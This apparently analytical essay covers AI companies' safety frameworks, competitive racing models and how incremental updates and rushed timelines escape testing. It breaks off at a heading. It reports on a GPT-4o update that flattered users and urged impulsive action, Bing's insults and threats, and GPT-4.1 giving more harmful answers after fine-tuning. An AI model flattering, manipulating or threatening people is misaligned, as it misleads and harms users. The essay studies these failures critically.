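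1 − (1 − 0.01)^50 ≈ 39%

If each exception carries an independent 1% risk of causing harm, the chance that at least one of them does so passes 50% after 69 exceptions. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the risk of a typical exception at an AI company.

The exceptions may still have been justified despite this calculation. If each gain was worth a 1% chance of the harm, then 50 such gains are worth roughly 50 such chances. The mistake is to treat 1% as zero, or to approve exceptions one at a time when nobody would have accepted their total risk at once. A company might well accept a 1% risk for an important launch but not a 39% risk for any number of launches.

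In practice the risks are probably correlated, because the same staff rely on the same tests and safeguards each time. In the extreme case, all the risk comes from a single hidden flaw that has a 1% chance of existing. The chance of any harm then stays at 1% however many exceptions the company makes, but if the flaw exists, all 50 releases have it.

A more realistic case lies between these two. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the company's exceptions are all harmless and a 10% chance that each one carries a 10% risk of harm. The first exception still has a 1% chance of causing harm, but 50 of them have a total chance of about 10%, well below 39%. After ten exceptions without harm, the chance that the company is in the dangerous situation falls from 10% to under 4%, so a manager who says "we've done this before and it was fine" is partly right. But that reasoning holds only if the next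 exception resembles the earlier ones, and a more capable model may fail in ways the older ones could not.

If the risk grows with each exception, the cumulative risk climbs much faster. A risk that starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each exception reaches 5.9% at the fiftieth. Hardly anyone would notice the increase from one exception to the next, but if the outcomes are again independent, the chance of at least one serious harm across all fifty is about 83%.

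### What rivals add

All of this could happen to a company with no competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed how competition could reduce safety further, even if every competitor wants to avoid a disaster.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

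When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, a team that cuts its safety slightly is a little more likely to win, but it adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. With *n* teams, these two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), capped at 1. So if two teams were already choosing less than full safety, four would choose half as much.

The next table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when *e* is 1 and μ is 2, which means that differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

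| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge makes things worse in this example because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team can be only as safe as its lead allows. With *e* at 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster.

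These results have exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than taking risks. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

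The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which each team chooses its safety level once and no regulator or customer punishes carelessness. Real AI companies release one system after another and watch what their rivals do. Armstrong and colleagues do describe a "ratchet effect", in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others until none of them gains by cutting further. But they calculate only the end point, so the model shows that competition could reduce safety in small steps, not that it does.

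*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed whenever they like, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as the gap widens. When the risk is high, both racing at full speed is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by slowing down. When the risk is low, both keep racing. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

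Suppose that profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced, and by 5% if both kept pace with safety research. Both would be better off holding back if racing carried a constant disaster risk of more than about 5% a year. If the risk were moderately above that level, they might still race because each expected the other to.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so knowing about their rivals cannot help them restrain each other. Since real companies can respond to each other repeatedly, the newer result is probably the better guide on this point. The models do not conflict on the number of competitors, since Fudenberg and Koh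 consider only two. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites another recent model, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

These results are all theoretical. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a simple race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

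The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was whether the opponent had just made an unsafe choice. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often, though this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so others need to repeat the experiment. The experiment also did not include a disaster that would hurt both players, which is the main worry about AI.

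### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, so both press ahead, even though both would be better off if both held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the AI companies' situation this way in July 2026.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a formal model of competing economies in which each side's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A side that pauses alone becomes less secure, so both cut their safety work to the minimum. The formula has no term for a disaster that would hurt both sides, which helps explain why racing wins in the model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, by contrast, that racing may not be in anyone's interest, because it increases several risks and makes opponents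 more likely to race.

Many of the people building these systems say they cannot easily slow down alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, reproduced in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, went further, saying that no actor was willing to stop alone.

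OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and the signers included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. But one count, based on LinkedIn figures, put the share of employees who signed at about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's 2026 policy revision, had rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma earlier that year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, he wrote that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat any one company's pause as an opportunity, though he said this could change. He did not name the companies.

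Karnofsky and the signers agree that a company that slowed down alone might lose ground. That is also true in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by exploiting the other's restraint. The race would not be a prisoner's dilemma if some company preferred racing even to a slowdown that bound everyone. Game theorists call that deadlock, and no agreement can solve it because at least one side does not want one. Karnofsky says he does not see the race as a coordination problem, which suggests he has something like deadlock in mind. But a rival that would exploit another company's pause might still accept a joint one.

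The situation could also be a stag hunt, which is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma because each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do too. The main obstacle is then mistrust. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models based on such games, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. One company might therefore face both if, for example, its rivals would all accept a common testing standard but none would delay a more powerful model.

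In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. This is weak evidence that the leading American companies could slow down together, because supporters don't have to give anything up until an agreement takes effect. The companies would also need a way to check on one another, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* points out.

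A company can stop alone, at least briefly. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. But a short pause after an embarrassing accident is much easier to justify than a long one while rivals carry on. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, thinks the companies helped create this problem. He told Axios, in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

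Competition can also affect how a company interprets its own test results. Karnofsky wrote that under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds could have forced the company to pause or slow down alone, with little visible benefit to the public. He had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions.

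## How small updates avoid the tests meant for large releases

The pressure Karnofsky described affects people who are interpreting test results. But if a company classes a release as a minor update, it may never run the full tests. Yet there are good safety reasons to release AI in small steps, and OpenAI has argued for doing so since 2019.

### The case for small steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only the smallest version. The company worried that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after outside researchers had studied how people might misuse it. OpenAI called this a staged release. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

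The company later turned this into a general doctrine called iterative deployment. It would release systems early and improve them in modest steps, learning from how people used and misused each one. Laboratory tests miss things that millions of users find, and gradual change gives governments and the public time to adapt. In its first Preparedness Framework, archived by AGORA, OpenAI credited iterative deployment with improving its safety infrastructure.

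Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took the idea further in a 2023 statement that Willison quotes. He wanted the technology to have "early and frequent contact with reality" to avoid "unspotted prediction errors". A company could release successive snapshots of a model from a single training run, so that users would get a series of slightly better AIs instead of an occasional big upgrade. If one snapshot turned out to be dangerous, its developers would know that a small recent change was the cause, and they could go back to a nearly identical older model.

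Incremental release depends on someone checking between the steps and being able to reverse them. OpenAI waited about three months between versions of GPT-2, though it could not have recalled a version once people had downloaded it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can undo an update within days, but only if it notices the problem. Users quickly complain about a chatbot that has become rude or slow. They are much less likely to reveal that it has become better at helping someone make a weapon, because hardly anyone asks for such help and those who do keep quiet. The company has to run tests to find that out, and it is most likely to skip them for small updates.

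### What sets off a test

Anthropic's current policy, from July 2026, no longer requires new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute. The company must now publish a risk analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, but the policy gives no figure for "significantly". Anthropic also promises a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, so it should eventually review a series of minor updates, though possibly months after customers began using them.

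OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to any new or updated release with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" if existing safeguards do not cover its risks. This is a good rule in principle because it compares a model with the danger itself instead of with an earlier model. But one of its examples, on incremental updates, returns to comparing the model with an earlier one by requiring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A large gain that the developers had predicted would not fit that example, although the general rule might still cover it. OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, three months before it announced the rewrite.

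Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), every new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first public release. A later version gets another only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Staff look for such gains after each round of post-training, the refinement that follows a model's main training. They consider general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size, and may add a lighter set of danger tests.

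Companies have some reason to use words rather than numbers to define which updates need testing. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning had let it improve models more often and with less training than before, so a rule based on computing power could miss a large gain. However, a vague rule is easier to get around.

### Five updates of 8%

Which model an update is compared with matters as much as how large an increase in capability triggers testing. Suppose a company has fully tested its original model, which has a capability of 100. It must test any model that is at least 10% more capable than the one it is compared with, and each update adds 8%.

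| Update | Capability | Gain over the last release | Gain over the last tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108.0 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 116.6 | 8% | 16.6%, so test |
| 3 | 126.0 | 8% | 8% |
| 4 | 136.0 | 8% | 16.6%, so test |
| 5 | 146.9 | 8% | 8% |

Suppose a company tests a new model only if it is at least 10% more capable than an earlier one, and each update is 8% more capable than the last. If the company compares each update with the previous release, it never runs a test. Its fifth update is 47% more capable than anything it has tested, and its tenth is 116% more capable. If it compares each update with the last tested model instead, every second update triggers a test, and no untested release is more than 8% ahead of a tested one.

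Google DeepMind's current framework measures gains from the last version that went through a full assessment, which is safer than measuring them from the last release. Anthropic compares a new model with all the models whose risks it has analysed in public, and an analysis in a system card is enough. If Anthropic published a brief analysis with every small update, each update would become part of the baseline for the next, and the rule would work much like a comparison with the last release.

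Even the safer comparison can let a dangerous model through. Suppose the dangerous level in the example is 125. The second update passes its test at 116.6, and the third reaches 126 without being tested. To prevent this, the company would have to act once a tested model scored above about 114, because an untested successor could be almost 10% better.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes an alert threshold set below each critical level, a margin Google calls a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level. It runs these tests at fixed intervals and after big jumps in capability.

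How well the buffer works depends on how accurately Google forecasts its models' improvement. An alert is also less useful once a model has set it off, since every stronger model will set it off too. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so Google did extra testing on its successor. Google may also move an alert threshold if it concludes a model remains far from the critical level. Moving it is reasonable if the tests show the threshold was in the wrong place, but not if the only reason is that nothing has gone wrong.

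An update can improve some capabilities more than others. It might raise general benchmark scores by 3% and knowledge of virology by much more. Running the full tests on every update would catch such gains but take too long. A compromise would be to run the automated tests for dangerous capabilities on every update and save the laboratory studies for models that do unexpectedly well.

### "No worse than before"

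Comparisons cause a similar problem when a company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. If the company judges the model against its last one, or against rivals' current models, it is using a moving baseline, because each release changes the standard for the next.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro card reports automated results for everyday content safety only as changes from Gemini 3 Pro. None is larger than a third of a percentage point, which is reassuring if Gemini 3 Pro was safe, but the figures don't show how often either model failed. Readers also can't add up the changes over several generations, because Google had improved its tests and warned that the results were not comparable with those in earlier cards. Improving the tests is good, and Google could still track change over time by also running each new version on the same old model. For the most severe risks, Google does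 compare models with fixed levels of capability.

Harm can also grow even when every model is as safe as the last. Suppose one answer in ten million does serious damage. If usage grows from one billion answers a day to three billion, damaging answers rise from 100 a day to 300, and the company can still truthfully report that its model is no worse than before.

When companies compare their new models with rivals' models, the baseline can rise even if usage stays the same. Suppose the best public model gives an attacker 10 units of help. A second company releases a model that gives 11 and points out that it has added only one. The first company then releases a model that gives 12 and makes the same argument. After ten such releases, attackers have 20 units of help, twice what they started with, even though each company's claims were true.

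### Added risk, compared with what?

The two companies in this example are arguing from marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this idea central to the debate over downloadable AI models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that researchers should ask how much more harm people could do with a model than with existing tools such as web search. They also found that, for most kinds of misuse, the available studies were too incomplete to show this.

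The defence of this approach is that a developer controls only the risk its own decision adds. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2, two graduate students at Brown University trained and published a model of the same size. From then on, OpenAI could prevent little misuse by withholding its own model. Anthropic argues more broadly in its 2026 policy that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research.

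This reasoning is hard to fault for a single decision, with everyone else's behaviour fixed. It is much weaker for a series of decisions, because each release becomes part of the baseline for a rival's next decision. A model that adds no risk today may also add a lot later, because if a rival repairs its safeguards or withdraws its model, attackers can switch to the one that supposedly made no difference. A company also usually knows much less about its rivals' safeguards than about its own.

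A fixed baseline keeps small capability gains from adding up unnoticed. OpenAI's threshold for help with biological weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research uses OpenAI's researchers in 2024 as the baseline. For one of its weapons thresholds, Anthropic suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Comparing the tenth small update with any of these baselines would measure the combined change from all ten.

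However, companies can use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a moving one to decide what to do about it. When OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models. Google writes that if other public models are as capable and have few protections, the marginal risk of its own release "is likely low". Some frameworks also let a company lower its requirements when a rival does.

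Anthropic's policy puts some limits on the argument that the company's own contribution to risk is small. If Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high but goes ahead partly on that basis, it must publish how it compared itself with competitors and what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that this lets Anthropic signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. The accumulated risk would then at least be on record, though this wouldn't require anyone to stop.

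### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The next day the company published its revised Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release. The promise did not cover GPT-4.1, because OpenAI did not classify it as a frontier model.

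GPT-4.1 was a substantial improvement on GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that it solved 54.6% of the problems in a standard test of software repair, compared with 33.2% for the older model. But when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and did not surpass the company's o3 model in intelligence. OpenAI had published a system card for o3. That month it also opened a web page of safety test results, which included GPT-4.1.

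Heidecke's argument is fairly strong for dangerous abilities. If a company has tested a stronger model and found that it cannot help much with a weapon, a weaker one probably can't either, although it might still be better at one particular task. The argument is weaker for behaviour, because a less capable model may be easier to misuse or more willing to deceive. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, reported that GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o after he and his colleagues fine-tuned both on insecure code. This was an artificial test, and few customers would fine-tune a model this way by accident, but one would expect a system card to report such differences.

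Because the card was missing, nobody outside OpenAI could check the company's tests when the model came out, though this does not show that OpenAI skipped any. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", and the company decides which deployments are major.

### The update that flattered people

Eleven days later, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they told it, including plainly bad ideas. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI later acknowledged that the new version had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published a detailed explanation on 2 May.

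The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together the changes had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. So testing each change separately would not have been enough.

Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no score to support them because none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update, which it later described as "the wrong call". Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position the night before the Challenger launch, when NASA wanted numbers to support their well-founded worry and they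 had few.

OpenAI said it would start treating behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them well. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and let some users volunteer to try updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and one of the lessons it listed was that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

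Iterative deployment partly worked here, as its defenders can point out, since users spotted the fault within days and OpenAI reversed it. But many dangerous abilities, unlike flattery, are not obvious to people using the product. Real users had also misled the company before the launch, because the people in the trial liked being flattered. And withdrawing the model could not undo the advice it had already given.

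Even a rule that sent every update through the danger tests in OpenAI's framework would probably have let the sycophantic update pass. The framework deals with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sycophancy was not among the abilities it tracked.

### Which model was Gemini 3 Deep Think?

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models spend more computing time on a problem before answering. An earlier version had its own card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). For the next generation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as a setting of the main model. According to Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, safety testers got access to the Gemini 3 version before subscribers did.

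On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think, still under the name Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google published the benchmark scores but no new safety results. Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about this, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. In a second reply, the spokesperson said Google had also run extra safety evaluations, and that these had shown the launch to be safe.

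Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days after the Deep Think update. The announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, described the model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think results. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, now says that the February version is built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The spokesperson's first answer was therefore wrong, and subscribers had spent a week using a model that Google had not yet announced or published a card for. Nothing on record shows whether the spokesperson knew this.

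The benchmark scores fit that explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.1% on the puzzles without Deep Think, so about 86% of the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and the updated Deep Think came with the new underlying model. This was hard to tell from the version number. 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 3.1 Pro for 'complex problem-solving'* noted that Google had never used a ".1" before and had marked the mid-year updates of the previous two generations with a ".5".

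Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google corrected its first statement. Google said that the update did not strictly fall under the framework's requirements, but that the company had run additional tests anyway and would share them soon. Mowshowitz was glad that Google had done the tests, but he said it was unacceptable to delay publishing them and to claim that they were optional.

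While people still believed that only the mode had changed, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google. He argued that a model's ability now depends on how much computing power someone spends on each question, so anyone willing to build the right software around an existing model could already go well beyond Deep Think. In his view, companies should therefore test each model the way an attacker would use it with, say, $1,000 to spend on one question. If they did, a new thinking mode would change little.

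Mowshowitz answered that this would excuse Google only if it had tested the original model with that kind of effort. He said Google's new method needed its own tests if it was better than what outsiders could build, and that making an expensive technique easy to use in itself increases what an attacker can do. Brown's argument did not apply to this release, since the model was new, but it shows another weakness in the triggers. A company can make a product far more capable without further training by letting the model think for longer.

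Google later reported the results of a full evaluation, focused on Deep Think mode, in the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model had reached none of the critical levels. It did considerably worse at cyberattacks with Deep Think than without it, once Google accounted for the extra computing cost. However, the average score on a set of AI research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27. The model also succeeded in almost every attempt at three problems that no earlier model had solved consistently. These problems test situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. Google did not give the dates of these tests, so outsiders cannot tell how many it had finished before 12 February.

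An earlier edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in force at the time, required a further risk assessment if a new version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". More than doubling a score on a leading reasoning test looks like a material increase, so Google's claim that the requirement did not apply is hard to accept. But Google says it made an assessment anyway, and if it did so before the launch, it complied with the rule.

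In April 2026, two months after the dispute, Google published the current wording. It is stricter in that gains now count from the last fully assessed version, but looser in that a material gain no longer requires a full assessment by itself. Google could now concede that the new Deep Think was much more capable and still decline to assess it fully, on the grounds that the model was probably far below a critical level. The same guess about Gemini 3.1 Pro would have been right in every area except cyberattacks, where the model had already passed the alert threshold.

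## How tests are shortened, skipped or not applied in-house

Google disputed whether its updated Deep Think needed a full assessment. Even when everyone agrees a model needs one, the tests may start late, end early or not happen.

### Microsoft's trial of Bing in India

In 2021, two years before OpenAI published its first safety framework, Microsoft and OpenAI set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said they agreed on capability levels at which the board would review a model before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment would include adding the model to a product such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft cited the board as evidence that it had started reviewing models well before any regulation required it, and said the process had covered GPT-4.

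In 2022 Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of Bing in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was not yet public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the trial to The New York Times in June 2024, in a story that used it as an example of how rarely OpenAI's safety procedures slowed anything down. He had heard that Microsoft never got the board's approval. He said the board learned of the trial from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

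Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the newspaper that the trial had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the story appeared, Microsoft looked again, withdrew the denial and confirmed Kokotajlo's account, according to the updated version on The Lowdown Blog (2024). The missing approval is well established because Microsoft has admitted it. The company's first answer also suggests that its press office still did not know which model the trial had used well over a year later.

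It is less certain what OpenAI's leaders knew. According to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, a New Yorker investigation from April 2026 reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the trial. Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board, reportedly heard about the trial informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

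Semafor found that early testers in the trial had reported problems with the chatbot before its public launch in February 2023, after which its insults and threats became widely known. But the safety board had no chance to consider the risks before the trial began. Although the board's approval was officially required, Microsoft could give users access to the model without seeking it.

### One week for GPT-4o

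OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework came in spring 2024 with GPT-4o, the model that would power ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company could release a model at the time only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The rule did not set a minimum length for testing.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the tests into a single week. Three unnamed people told the newspaper that safety staff had felt pressured to hurry because the company's leaders had set a May launch date. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

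OpenAI didn't dispute that the tests took a week. A representative of the team that ran them, who also spoke anonymously, said that a week was enough, though the timing had been "squeezed". He had seen the problem coming in April, gone to the company's leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, and agreed on a fallback plan. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lindsey Held, a company spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

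The fallback plan was a good idea because it let a bad test result change what OpenAI launched, even if the launch date was fixed. It would have worked best with clear results, because ambiguous ones need further tests and debate about what they mean. The team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results.

The party is weak evidence, since companies book events in advance and can cancel them. It is also unclear whether OpenAI broke any rule. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass, but they were upset that the company treated its new procedure as an afterthought. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on long-term safety and resigned days after the launch, wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was judging the company as a whole, so his statement is not evidence about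 these particular tests.

OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch. Until then, outsiders could not compare the company's assurances with its results.

### From months to days

OpenAI's promise of more time seems not to have lasted. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate the company's newest models. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They also said that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI was devoting less time and fewer resources to reducing the risks. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months and o3 for a few days. The sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up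 with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. This is a reasonable defence up to a point. In 2022 testers had to invent many of their methods while they examined GPT-4, and rerunning an existing test takes much less time. A company that improves its models every few months also can't spend half a year testing each one.

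But automation helps with some tests more than others. A computer can run thousands of multiple-choice questions about virology overnight, while a specialist trying to get dangerous help out of an unfamiliar model needs time to learn how it behaves. Outside groups usually also start with less access and less knowledge of the model than the company's own staff. Cutting human testers' time to a few days therefore does more harm than the same cut to automated tests. With eight separate sources, it is hard to doubt that testing got shorter, but it is harder to say how much worse it became, because anonymous testers can describe the pressure they felt but not what they would have found with another month.

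### Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's missing framework

A company can also finish its tests on time but publish the results late. In 2023 the leading developers, including Google, promised the White House that they would publish safety reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025, and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said it had not published a card at launch because the release was "experimental". It said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

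Google published the model card well before that point, and a late card doesn't prove that the tests were late. But people were already using the model before the card came out, and an experimental model can do the same harm as a finished one. Calling the model experimental changed only what Google thought it had to disclose and when. The first version of the card also had little detail and didn't mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework, though Google later added more.

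xAI was late with the rules themselves. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 it joined other companies in promising to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. It met that date with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, as Gallagher reports, and published a fuller version in August, six months late. The draft had promised a finished policy within three months, so xAI missed a second deadline that it had set for itself.

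In July, after missing the deadlines for its framework and before publishing the fuller version, xAI released Grok 4, its most powerful model up to then. The delay mattered because xAI had no finished framework to apply to that release. Critics therefore had very little to compare its conduct with, unlike when a company breaks a rule it has already written.

### Why testing gets whatever time is left

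GPT-4o is the clearest example of a launch date cutting into testing time. Suppose a company plans 16 weeks to build a model and four weeks to test it, and has announced the launch date. If building takes 15% longer than planned, a fairly ordinary delay, it runs over by 2.4 weeks. That leaves 1.6 weeks for testing, a cut of 60%. The cut happens without anyone deciding on it, because testing comes last and the launch date does not move.

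Testing earlier versions, as OpenAI's team did with its rehearsals, reduces the problem but can't remove it. The company still has to test the version it will release, which exists only at the end of development.

The people responsible for testing also lacked the power to stop the launch, and nobody in either account blocked a release. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. In the Bing case, the safety board did have the authority to approve or refuse a model, but Microsoft ran the trial without its approval.

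Leaks may exaggerate how often this happens, because people go to reporters about rushed launches but not about launches that a careful manager postponed. Testing can delay part of a product, as when OpenAI at first held back some of GPT-4o's audio and video features to continue its safety work. Fixed dates are also useful, because engineers, customers and outside testers need to know when to be ready. A fixed date becomes dangerous when nobody is prepared to act on the test results.

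### Models that never reach a release date

All these rules apply when a company releases a model to the public, so a model that stays inside the company may not trigger them. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, requires safeguards during development only for models with "Critical" capability.

Staff have sensible reasons to see in-house use as harmless. The usual fear is that a criminal will ask a model for help, and a company's own researchers aren't criminals. They work in isolated computing environments and can switch a model off. Some research, such as testing how much a model could help an attacker, also can't be done with every protection in place. And a laboratory runs so many small experiments that fully reviewing each one would stop its work, including its safety research.

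These reasons depend on the danger coming from the person using the model. They are much weaker for agents that work through long tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, because an agent can do damage even when every employee behaves well. In its September 2026 account of the Astra model, OpenAI wrote that a model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm even without a malicious user, and that this risk applies to internal development as well as release.

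Another problem with tying safety rules to release is that a company may never intend to release a research model. It then never has to run the pre-release tests, however capable the model is.

### The Hugging Face incident

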